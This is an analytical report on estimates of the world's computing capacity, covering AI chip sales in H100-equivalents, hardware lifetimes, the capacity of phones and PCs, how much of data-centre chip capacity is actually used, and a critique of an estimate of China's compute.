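The price trends come from Epoch AI's data on 470 chips. AI Impacts used machine-learning chips for its low estimate because the older ones offered only middling performance per dollar, though recent ones are among the best. Performance per dollar improved fastest for machine-learning chips, doubling every 2.07 years, against 2.95 years for the best-value chips.

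Google has published the speed of only one of its TPU sites, in Oklahoma, at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. AI Impacts used that site alone for its low figure, and for its high figure assumed that all seven of Google's TPU sites were as large. It added these 16-bit speeds to the 32-bit speeds of the graphics chips, reasoning that the two formats cover the same range of numbers. That doesn't justify adding them, because a chip's speed in a format can't be inferred from the format's range. The effect is small, though, because the TPUs are less than 1% of the total.

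How much hardware the total represents depends on numerical precision. A total of 4 × 10²¹ FLOPS equals the rated speed of about 60 million H100s in 32-bit operations, but only about 2 million in 8-bit operations. Comparing the 2023 figure with a count of AI chips in 8-bit operations could therefore give an error of a factor of thirty.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that it had not considered the difference between typical and maximum performance, and that its figures probably reflect the maximum. That suits an estimate of installed capacity, but it weakens the one check AI Impacts made, which compared the operations actually done in training PaLM with the rated speed of the world's chips. It calculated that the training had used about 0.01% of the world's graphics chips and TPUs for 64 days, and found this plausible. The check is also very loose, because 0.1% or 0.001% would have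 seemed plausible too.

The only independent figure to compare with AI Impacts' estimate comes from a reader who commented on the 2015 page. The reader counted computers and got 15–30 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for November 2021, less than a hundredth of AI Impacts' estimate. But the reader described a typical graphics card as doing a few trillion operations per second, then wrote down 3 billion. With that corrected, the reader's 4 billion computers would have about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPS, somewhat above AI Impacts' high estimate. The corrected total is surely too high, since many of the 4 billion are phones.

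### How long does hardware last?

Anyone who estimates capacity from spending has to decide how many past years of purchases to include. If the capacity people buy each year grows at a rate *g*, and this year they bought an amount *A*, then:

total = *A* × (1 + 1/(1 + *g*) + 1/(1 + *g*)² + …)

with one term for each year that hardware lasts. The total comes to this many times the latest year's purchases:

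| Growth in capacity bought | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 6 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 3.0 | 6.0 | no limit |
| 25% a year | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 50% a year | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 86% a year | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

AI Impacts' multiplier of three for 2015 is therefore correct only if purchases weren't growing. The table also shows that a mistake about lifetimes changes the total fairly little when purchases are growing quickly. At 86% growth, the total is only about a fifth higher if hardware lasts forever than if it lasts three years. When growth is slow, doubling the lifetime nearly doubles the total.

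The three-year life in the 2023 low estimate comes from the Titan supercomputer. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, studied its 18,688 graphics chips over its six productive years, during which engineers had to rework the chips' hardware three times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's short summary of the study, also titled *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, attributes many of the failures to an unusual cause, silver sulphide that corroded a resistor on the circuit boards from 2016. Titan is therefore a poor guide to how long chips without that resistor last.

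Newer evidence suggests that chips last longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips and 0.82% of its H100s per year. These rates are based on only six replaced cards, and the H100s had been running for less than five months, so they can't show what happens in year seven. But Zeoli also notes that Google's cloud service switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after they came out, while they still worked. Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, uses its graphics chips heavily for five to six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

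By contrast, Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that the chips have a useful life of one to three years. He cites an unnamed Google architect's view that heat and electrical stress wear them out in that time. That is hard to reconcile with the Jean Zay chips, which were busy 85% to 94% of the time for over five years. He also argues that an old chip may not be worth running when a new one is four or five times faster. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says his company's chips have a useful life of five to six years (Fortune, 2026).

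This dispute is mostly about money. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over more years reports higher profits, and Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns investors that old chips can work perfectly well without earning back what they cost. But a chip counts towards installed capacity as long as it still works and someone still has it. By March 2026 a V100, Nvidia's leading data centre chip in 2018, sold second-hand for $60, a fall of 99.4%, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), though its rated speed had not changed. The six-year average in AI Impacts' best guess therefore looks reasonable for 2023, and perhaps a little short.

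### The same check in 2026

By late 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 175 billion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's figures. At that price, 10²² FLOPS costs about $57 billion. Gartner expects the world to spend $879 billion on data centre systems in 2026 (IT-Online, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*, 2026). Less than four weeks of that spending would now buy the capacity that AI Impacts thought too expensive for the whole world in 2015. Buying 10²⁴ FLOPS would cost $5.7 trillion, or a little under $1 trillion a year for chips that last six years. These sums cover only the chips, not the servers around them, and the same capacity in 32-bit operations would cost roughly thirty times as much.

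This shows how quickly a check against world output goes out of date, though it doesn't make Naik right about 2014. Gartner has also had to update its own figures. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast $822 billion for data centre systems, and by October it had raised that forecast by $57 billion.

Rising spending has also become a worse guide to rising capacity, because some of the extra money now pays for higher memory prices and adds no FLOPS. Spending on data centre systems is set to grow by 74% in 2026, from $506 billion in 2025. Computing speed per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, and multiplying the two growth factors suggests that the world is buying 2.6 times as much new capacity as a year earlier. But memory prices have more than doubled over the past twelve months, and Gartner says that the increase is spreading to servers, PCs and phones.

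## How much computing hardware is there in 2026?

AI chip designers' accounts and public statements give enough detail to estimate how many of each model they have sold, which is a better method than dividing total spending by a price. By Epoch AI's count, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The total was probably above 30 million by mid-2026. By a rough estimate, the combined speed of the world's phones, PCs, consoles and ordinary servers is a little below that of the AI chips in 8-bit operations and well above it in 32-bit operations.

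### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia, the largest seller. Nvidia reports its data centre division's revenue from computing hardware every quarter, and this totalled $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It doesn't consistently report revenue for each model, so Epoch splits the total using what Nvidia's managers tell investors about it. Epoch then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

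The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 shows how this works. Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time, earned $11 billion, about a third of the total, so the total was about $33 billion. Epoch estimates that the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules, earned about 13% of revenue in this period. Nearly all the rest came from the Hopper generation, meaning the H100 and the H200 (an H100 with more memory). The middle of Epoch's price range for each chip then gives:

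| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | Rated speed (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 297,000 | 2.5 | 743,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $17.7 billion | $28,200 | 628,000 | 1 | 628,000 |
| H20 | $4.3 billion | $12,200 | 352,000 | 0.15 | 53,000 |
| Total | $33.0 billion | | 1.28 million | | 1.42 million |

Blackwell brought in a third of the revenue and made up less than 25% of the chips, but it supplied more than half of the rated speed. About 70% of that financial quarter fell in 2024, so about 208,000 of the Blackwell chips belong to the last three months of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives 201,000 for those months.

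The prices are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch's range for this Blackwell model is $33,000 to $42,000, so $11 billion could have bought between 262,000 and 333,000 chips. Epoch estimates prices from press reports, analysts and production costs. It also has to allow for customers who buy whole servers from Nvidia, because an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips inside it. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to build more servers than Nvidia does, which limits the effect.

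Nvidia's sales figures provide one good check on Epoch's estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. His Blackwell figure counted pieces of silicon, and each chip contains two, so it means 3 million chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100-equivalents, Huang's figures come to about 11.5 million and Epoch's to about 10.7 million, or 7% less.

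This check is only partly independent, though, because Epoch raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's count. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch attributes $126 billion of revenue to them. Epoch offers several possible explanations for the difference without settling on one. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and Epoch's estimate of it was 15% too low.

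### The other makers

Google buys its finished TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate how many it bought. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI hardware in its 2024 financial year and said that custom chips made up 65% to 70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The paper calculates the price of a TPU from an estimated manufacturing cost plus Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch's table lists about 2.2 million TPUs for 2024, mostly at $2,700 to $6,000 each. Together they had only as much computing capacity as about 730,000 of Nvidia's H100s, because TPUs were much slower.

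AMD rarely reports sales of its AI chips separately from those of its ordinary processors, so the estimate relies on a few remarks, such as a statement that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, You and colleagues combined outside analysts' estimates, which differed widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei to make about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. You and colleagues sided with SemiAnalysis because its work was far more detailed.

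Epoch is least sure about Amazon. You et al. knew of about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in two data centres, guessed that these were about half of the total, and estimated that there were 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025. Their timeline implies that Amazon deployed about 390,000 H100-equivalents in each of the last two quarters of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives 221,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter. Epoch has since switched to a figure that Amazon disclosed. Errors of this size have little effect on the total, because Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of it.

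The last step is to convert the chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch's table gives these ratios and prices (for Google and Amazon, the price is what they pay their suppliers):

| Chip | Maker | Rated speed (H100 = 1) | Price | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
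| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | $12,500 | $9,500 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | $2,700 | $13,600 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | $20,000 | $26,000 |

Chinese buyers paid more than three times as much per rated operation for the H20 as other buyers paid for the H100. They had few alternatives, since American rules kept the faster chips out of China. But the H20 also has more memory than an H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), and for some work memory matters more than arithmetic speed.

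### The total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch published that figure on 8 January 2026, but its Nvidia data stopped at October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch also says that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The number of chips matches the number of H100-equivalents only because the slower and faster chips average about one H100 each.

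Two rough calculations suggest a total of about 32 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The first starts from Voronoi's figures, which add up to 4.5 million sold in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, sales would be 5.7 million and 7.1 million in the next two quarters, bringing the total to about 33 million by the end of June 2026. The second starts from the mid-2025 total of about 12 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which makes 31 million.

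One more quarter at a similar pace would bring the total to about 40 million by the end of September. Epoch has seen no clear sign of a slump. Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

At the H100's rated speeds, the totals in FLOPS are:

| Date | H100-equivalents sold | 8-bit FLOPS | 16-bit FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| About October 2025 | 15 million | 3.0 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²² |
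| End of 2025 | 20 million | 4.0 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Mid-2026 | 32 million | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² |
| End of September 2026 | 40 million | 7.9 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² |

Most of Epoch's estimates for a single chip and quarter could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The total should be more accurate, since some of the errors cancel out. Around October 2024, AI chips alone passed 10²² FLOPS in 8-bit operations, the lowest figure Naik gave for all the world's computers running at full capacity in 2014.

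### How fast is it growing?

At the start of 2026, Epoch estimated that global AI compute capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) since 2022, doubling every seven months (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). By late October, Epoch had replaced this single trend with two: roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At the newer rate, sales double every nine months.

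One trend line no longer fits sales because growth has slowed. Fourth-quarter sales rose from 91,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 to 534,000 in 2023, about 1.9 million in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025, multiplying by 5.9, 3.5 and 2.4. Epoch says the evidence for a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may just reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026.

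Part of the early growth comes from how Epoch built the data, because the series for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024. Those three supplied a quarter of the total in the first three months of that year. Excluding them, sales grew about 2.8 times during 2024 instead of 3.5 times. Epoch assumes that their earlier sales were small, which may be right for AMD, but Amazon is unlikely to have gone from nothing to 375,000 chips in one quarter.

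A count that starts from zero can also exaggerate growth. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that the supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Epoch's count of cumulative sales grows by nearly that much, but only because it leaves out everything sold before 2022, including almost two years of A100s. Quarterly sales are a better guide, and they grew about a hundredfold between the second quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026.

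### What a count of sales leaves out

Epoch doesn't subtract broken or retired chips from its total. In early 2025 it estimated that failures had removed about 7% of the capacity sold, or 27% at worst. The share should be smaller now because so much of the hardware is new. All the chips in Epoch's data from 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so losing every one of them would lower the mid-2026 total by only 5%.

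Because sales are growing so quickly, a delay of a few months in switching on new chips takes away far more capacity than years of breakdowns. Epoch counts a chip once its maker has delivered it, but the owner still has to install it in a building with enough power and cooling. For the end of 2025, Epoch assumed this took one quarter, which reduced the 20 million chips sold to 16 million running. With a delay of two quarters, about 12 million would have been running. Both running totals are estimates.

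Epoch AI's data leave out some chips. They cover six companies that together make the large majority of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, and China's Huawei and Cambricon. They don't cover smaller makers or the L40, one of Nvidia's cheaper data centre chips, which an analyst expected to earn $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. They also exclude the graphics cards in gaming PCs, although some people run AI on them.

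Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. By contrast, most general-purpose capacity in 2007 was in homes and offices.

### Capacity for what?

A chip's rated speed measures only arithmetic. That suits some work, but it is a poor guide to inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read from memory both the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far. When that text is long, the chip can spend more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. A chip with faster memory then gets more done, even if its arithmetic is no faster.

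Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the users are AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while the chips' total rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), describes Epoch's model, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process. The estimated capacity depends on the size and speed of the memory, how quickly chips exchange data, and whether they support low-precision arithmetic. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's rated speed but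 73% of its capacity for agents, so each rated operation on a Blackwell provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as one on the average of all other chips.

Epoch also compared the index with a real model, Kimi K3, running on the GB300, the newer Blackwell chip, and found that it reached about half the modelled throughput. If every chip reaches only half its modelled throughput, world capacity is half of Epoch's estimate, but the 4.6-fold growth is unchanged. If older chips come closer to their modelled throughput, growth was slower than 4.6-fold, because the GB300 supplied so much of it. One test of one chip isn't enough to determine which is true. Epoch expects growth to slow, because moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied a chip's inference capacity by eight, while moving to Rubin should multiply it by only about 2.2.

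NVIDIA reports that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions. Epoch's model gives only about a fourfold gain per megawatt, because its eightfold gain is per chip and a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200. NVIDIA's figure is a seller's best case, and the benchmark's requests were shorter than in Epoch's model, at about 27,000 tokens on average. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of five for nearly the same job.

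How much work chips do also depends on how a company arranges them. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a system that Nvidia announced in 2025. One group of chips handles the part of the work that needs the most arithmetic, and another handles the part that needs the most memory. The system gets more work out of its chips than one in which every chip does both parts, without a change in any chip's rated speed.

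A GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H200 for arithmetic, and perhaps 4 to 8 times as fast for agents with long histories. Both figures are valid, but a world total can use only one of them. The H100-equivalent is the best unit for adding up different chips because the ratings are public and don't depend on this year's software, though it understates how much the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown.

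### Everything else

Phones, PCs, consoles and servers are harder to count. The table below is a rough calculation, not a published estimate, and multiplies the approximate number of each device by a round figure for the peak speed of a typical one in use.

The research firm IDC expects people to buy 1.12 billion smartphones in 2026, down 12.9% from 2025, according to the newsletter The AI Weekly Brief. Based on yearly sales, nearly 5 billion phones are in use if each lasts about four years. Second Thoughts says that factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before late 2022, which comes to about 400 million over four years. The PC and server figures assume yearly sales of about 250 million PCs and 13 million servers, each used for six years.

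| Devices | Number in use | 32-bit speed of each (trillion) | Total, 32-bit FLOPS | 8-bit speed of each (trillion) | Total, 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 5 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| PCs, without separate graphics chips | 1.5 billion | 1 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 4 | 0.6 × 10²² |
| Separate graphics chips in PCs | 400 million | 5 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 30 | 1.2 × 10²² |
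| Games consoles | 300 million | 4 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8 | 0.2 × 10²² |
| Ordinary servers | 80 million | 3 | 0.2 × 10²¹ | 12 | 0.1 × 10²² |
| All of these | | | 7.4 × 10²¹ | | 4.6 × 10²² |
| AI chips, mid-2026 | | | 2.1 × 10²¹ at most | | 6.3 × 10²² |

The AI chips have about 1.4 times the capacity of everything else at 8 bits, but everything else has at least 3.5 times the capacity of the AI chips at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure for AI chips is based on applying the H100's ratio of 32-bit to 8-bit speed to all of them. It is probably too high, because most of the extra speed of newer chips is in low-precision arithmetic.

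The other devices combined could easily have more 8-bit capacity than the AI chips. Phones make up more than half of the other devices' total, and the average of 5 trillion operations per second per phone is a guess. Recent expensive phones are several times faster, while many cheap and old ones have no AI processor. An average of 2 trillion would lower the total for all other devices to 3.1 × 10²², and an average of 10 trillion would raise it to 7.1 × 10²², which is more than the AI chips have.

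The 32-bit figures are a little more certain. Graphics chips and consoles total 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS. AI Impacts' best guess for the world's graphics chips in early 2023, including the AI chips of that time, was 4 × 10²¹ FLOPS. The two estimates share no data, though both depend on rough guesses about how long hardware lasts.

These totals are also a poor guide to whether the devices could do the same work. A large language model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and most phones have between 4 and 12. Running the model on phones would mean splitting it across dozens of them and passing data between them over a wireless network for every token. So although the world's phones have nearly nine times the rated 8-bit speed of Colossus 2, they have almost no capacity for the work that Epoch's inference index measures.

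## How much of the installed capacity is actually used?

Hilbert and López estimate that between 1986 and 2007 people used only 6–9% of the installed capacity of the world's general-purpose computers, measured by time. AI chips in big data centres are used much more fully, but a long-running job probably still gets about a quarter of their rated operations, and chips that answer users' requests often achieve much less.

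### Hours of use

Hilbert and López got their 6–9% figure by multiplying the capacity of each kind of machine by the time people said they spent using it. They estimated that company servers were in use about a third of the time, which agrees with another team's more detailed inventory of servers.

Counting hours of use changes which machines matter. The table below gives Hilbert and López's shares for 2007. The hours in the last column are calculated from those shares, assuming that computers overall were in use 9% of the time. At that rate, servers would have been in use for a third of the day.

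| | Share of installed capacity | Share of gross effective capacity | Implied hours of use per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% | 1.7 |
| Games consoles | 25% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Phones and handheld organisers | 6% | 13% | 4.7 |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% | 7.9 |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% | about 24 |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% | – |

PCs and consoles had 91% of the capacity but only 72% of the use, while servers and supercomputers had about 3% of the capacity and 15% of the use. The phone figure of nearly five hours a day looks too high, since few people in 2007 used their phones that much. But assuming one hour a day instead would only lower the overall rate from 9% to about 8%.

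The computation done was lower still, because most processors are lightly loaded even while someone is using the machine. Hilbert and López had no statistics on processor load during the hours of use, so, as they point out, their method overstates the contribution of phones and understates that of supercomputers.

If processors averaged a tenth of their rated speed while in use (an invented but reasonable figure), the world's computers were doing 0.6–0.9% of the operations they could have done. That is near the top of Kurzweil's range for home computers. Naik's factor of a hundred may well have been right as a ratio, though not for the total he applied it to.

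### Where AI chips lose capacity

An AI chip costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner has a strong reason to keep it busy. Google's engineers track how well they manage this by multiplying three shares, which Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, define roughly as follows:

- Allocation is the share of all chip-time in which a job holds every chip it needs at once. A job that needs 1,000 chips and has 999 can't start, so those 999 count as idle.
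- Progress is the share of allocated time in which the job does work that it keeps. If a machine fails, everything since the last saved copy counts as lost.
- Speed is the time the job's arithmetic would take at the chips' rated speed, divided by the time it really took.

The product is the share of the rated operations that end up doing something useful.

Allocation is the easiest of the three to get right. Google's internal jobs score above 95% whatever their size. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, comes close. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 155,410 of its AI chips, of a dozen types, over six months of 2025. The chips ran 14 million jobs for 81 departments, though not the initial training of the largest models, which usually happens on separate clusters. High-priority jobs claimed only 68% of the chips' capacity. Cheap low-priority jobs, which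 Alibaba can stop whenever a more important job needs the chips, raised the total to 93%.

Some idle chips are hard to allocate. If a job takes two chips in an eight-chip server, a job that needs a whole server can't use the other six. A server can also run out of ordinary processors before it runs out of AI chips. Large jobs are also hard to place because their chips exchange a lot of data and work best under the same network switch. Li and colleagues calculated that the cluster's spare capacity could fit 32 jobs of 128 Nvidia H20 chips if the chips could be anywhere, but only 17 if each job had to stay under one switch.

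A chip assigned to a job may still have nothing running on it. Zhang and Liao (2026) found in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* that in 52.7% of 40 million job records Alibaba published for the same cluster, the job never became ready to run its program. This figure counts records rather than hours, so it doesn't mean Alibaba lost half of its chip-time. About 80% of the records are for offline inference (batches of requests that nobody is waiting for), and only 42% of these became ready, compared with 92% of training jobs, which tend to be longer.

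The best measurements of how long chips sit idle while assigned to jobs come from *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which took a reading every second from 756 Nvidia chips in an academic AI cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs that ran for at least two hours, the chips were active for 61% of the time that the jobs held them. For 24% of that time no program was loaded on the chip, for instance because the job was still downloading a model, and for the other 15% a program was loaded but doing almost nothing.

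Lei and colleagues counted a chip as waiting only if its computing and memory activity stayed under 5% for at least five seconds and it was moving very little data, so "active" time includes shorter pauses and very light use. About half of the waits came just after the chip had exchanged data with the rest of its server. A third followed a burst of computing, and most of the others followed network traffic.

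### How fast do busy chips run?

Many reports of "GPU utilisation" come from a standard Nvidia tool that measures how much of the time a chip is running anything at all. This can mislead, because a job that keeps just one of an A100 chip's 108 blocks of processing circuits busy can register as 100% utilisation (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026, *Plenty of Room in the Middle*).

Sheinberg and colleagues recorded the share of computing blocks in use on 319 A100s at Princeton University, ten times a second. The average was 29% over ten days in autumn 2024, even though researchers waited a median of nearly two hours for one chip and two days for several. The system gave each job whole chips, but half of the jobs used less than 5% of their chip's computing blocks on average.

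Even the share of a chip's blocks that are busy overstates how much arithmetic it does, because a block can count as busy while it waits for data from memory. Figures from large training runs give a better idea of how many operations chips actually perform. Meta reported that it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 at 38% to 43% of the rated 16-bit speed of its H100s.

Software matters here as much as hardware. Li and colleagues describe a chip from a company other than Nvidia that had better specifications than the H20 but ran generative AI only 80% as fast, because key parts of the software didn't suit its design. Alibaba's engineers later made some models run up to 43% faster on the same chip, though its rated speed hadn't changed.

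These measurements allow a rough multiplication for a cluster of 1,000 H100s running long jobs in 16-bit arithmetic:

| | Share that remains | Speed left (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed of all the chips | 100% | 990 |
| Chips that hold a job | 93% | 921 |
| Time in which the job is active | 61% | 562 |
| Speed reached while active | 40% | 225 |

This cluster's utilisation is 57% measured by time and 23% measured by operations. The three shares come from Alibaba, a university and Meta, so their product illustrates the method and doesn't describe a real cluster. As a check, Google's training of PaLM averaged 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS over 64 days on 6,144 TPUs with a combined rating of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. That is 27% of the rating, counting the time lost to interruptions, and is close to the 24% obtained by multiplying the last two shares in the table.

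The share of capacity used is lower across all the AI chips sold, because some aren't running yet. If 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, as Epoch AI assumes, then 23% of the running chips' capacity is about 18% of the capacity sold.

Broader surveys give different figures. Zhang and Liao cite a review that puts utilisation at 25% to 50% in large companies' clusters, including those of Alibaba and Microsoft. They also cite a survey by the software company Cast AI that found an average of 5% across more than 23,000 business clusters. These businesses probably do use their chips less than the large companies, but part of the gap may come from different definitions of utilisation.

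### Why inference does worse

Training can run around the clock, but a chip that answers people's requests can only work when requests arrive. In Lei and colleagues' cluster, programs serving live requests were idle for 61% of the time they were loaded, compared with 12–13% for training and offline inference.

Lei and colleagues suspected that commercial services would show the same pattern, so they replayed the timing and lengths of real requests through a language model on their own chips, in 30-minute runs. Chips were idle for 14% of the time with one set of chat traffic to Alibaba's Qwen models and 76% with Microsoft's coding traffic. Coding requests were short, so the chip finished each one quickly and was then idle for several seconds until the next arrived. The percentages would differ elsewhere, because the replay used one fairly small model on one type of chip, but the gap between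 them shows how much idle time depends on the traffic.

At Alibaba, online inference made up over half of the workload, and the median job kept only 6% of its chips' computing blocks busy. The median was 26% for services running Qwen, about 10% for those running recommendation models, and about 3% for those running BERT, an older and much smaller language model. So the share of rated operations actually done across Alibaba's whole cluster is probably well below the 23% in the example.

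Some of this idleness is deliberate. Alibaba's departments reserve enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, plus spares in case something breaks, and leave many of them idle at night. Language models also tend to fill a chip's memory long before they use all its computing power. The rest is hard to use because a second large model won't fit on the chip.

### Working backwards from use

If utilisation were well known, it would give another way to estimate how many chips exist: add up the work they do, then divide by the share of time they are working. Nick Corvino tried this for China in 2026, in one of the two articles that make up ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk is a newsletter about China and technology). His calculation has four steps:

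1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference in China need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Chips deployed for inference are busy about 55% of the time, so the country needs 431,000 of them.
3. Training needs another 128,000, which gives about 558,000. Corvino estimated that Chinese organisations use 298 million H100-hours a year for training and research, and assumed that training chips work four months a year at 80% utilisation.
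4. Only about 20% of all the chips in China are operating at any moment, because others are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the answer by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and what Corvino calls the common range. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the whole fleet, and 40% to 70% for inference chips. The table shows what the answer would be, in millions of H100-equivalents:

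| Share of the whole fleet operating | Inference chips 40% busy | 55% busy | 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Changing only the 20% figure gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million. Corvino warns that each percentage point shifts the total by about 186,000, but that is an average over his range. Lowering the figure from 20% to 19% adds about 147,000, while lowering it from 11% to 10% adds more than 500,000.

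The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. Step 2 already allows for chips that are deployed but waiting, and step 3 allows for training chips that sit idle for eight months a year. Step 4 then divides by a fleet-wide utilisation rate, which normally accounts for that idle time already. Averaged over the whole year, the training hours equal about 34,000 chips running continuously, so total demand is about 271,000 chips. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million chips, half of Corvino's answer.

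If Corvino's 20% counts only chips that are in reserve or not yet switched on as unused, then four-fifths of China's chips would be in that state, whereas Epoch AI assumed about one-fifth for the world. The 20% may also be out of date. Wccftech's *China's AI Clusters Were Reported To Be Only 20% Utilized* gives that figure for the period before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its popular models, and reports that use has risen a great deal since.

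The 237,000 figure is no more certain. Corvino converts business use into chips at about 800,000 tokens per H100-hour. He also estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100s, though at the business rate they would need nearly 16,000. Smaller models might explain the difference, but he gives only the results, not the calculations behind them.

A ChinaTalk reader raised a bigger problem. The Chinese government says the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, which at 800,000 tokens per H100-hour would take 7.3 million H100s running continuously. China almost certainly doesn't have that many. Either chips process tokens much faster than Corvino assumed, or the official count includes many tokens that take little compute to process. The starting figure could therefore be further off than the 20% estimate.

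### What is the match with the supply count worth?

Corvino's colleague Aqib Zakaria separately counted the chips that China bought, smuggled, made or rented, and the two didn't compare numbers until both had finished. Zakaria's total was 2.7 million according to Corvino and 2.8 million in the version ChinaTalk published, either way close to Corvino's estimate. ChinaTalk took this as a sign that it might be on the right track, though Corvino noted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

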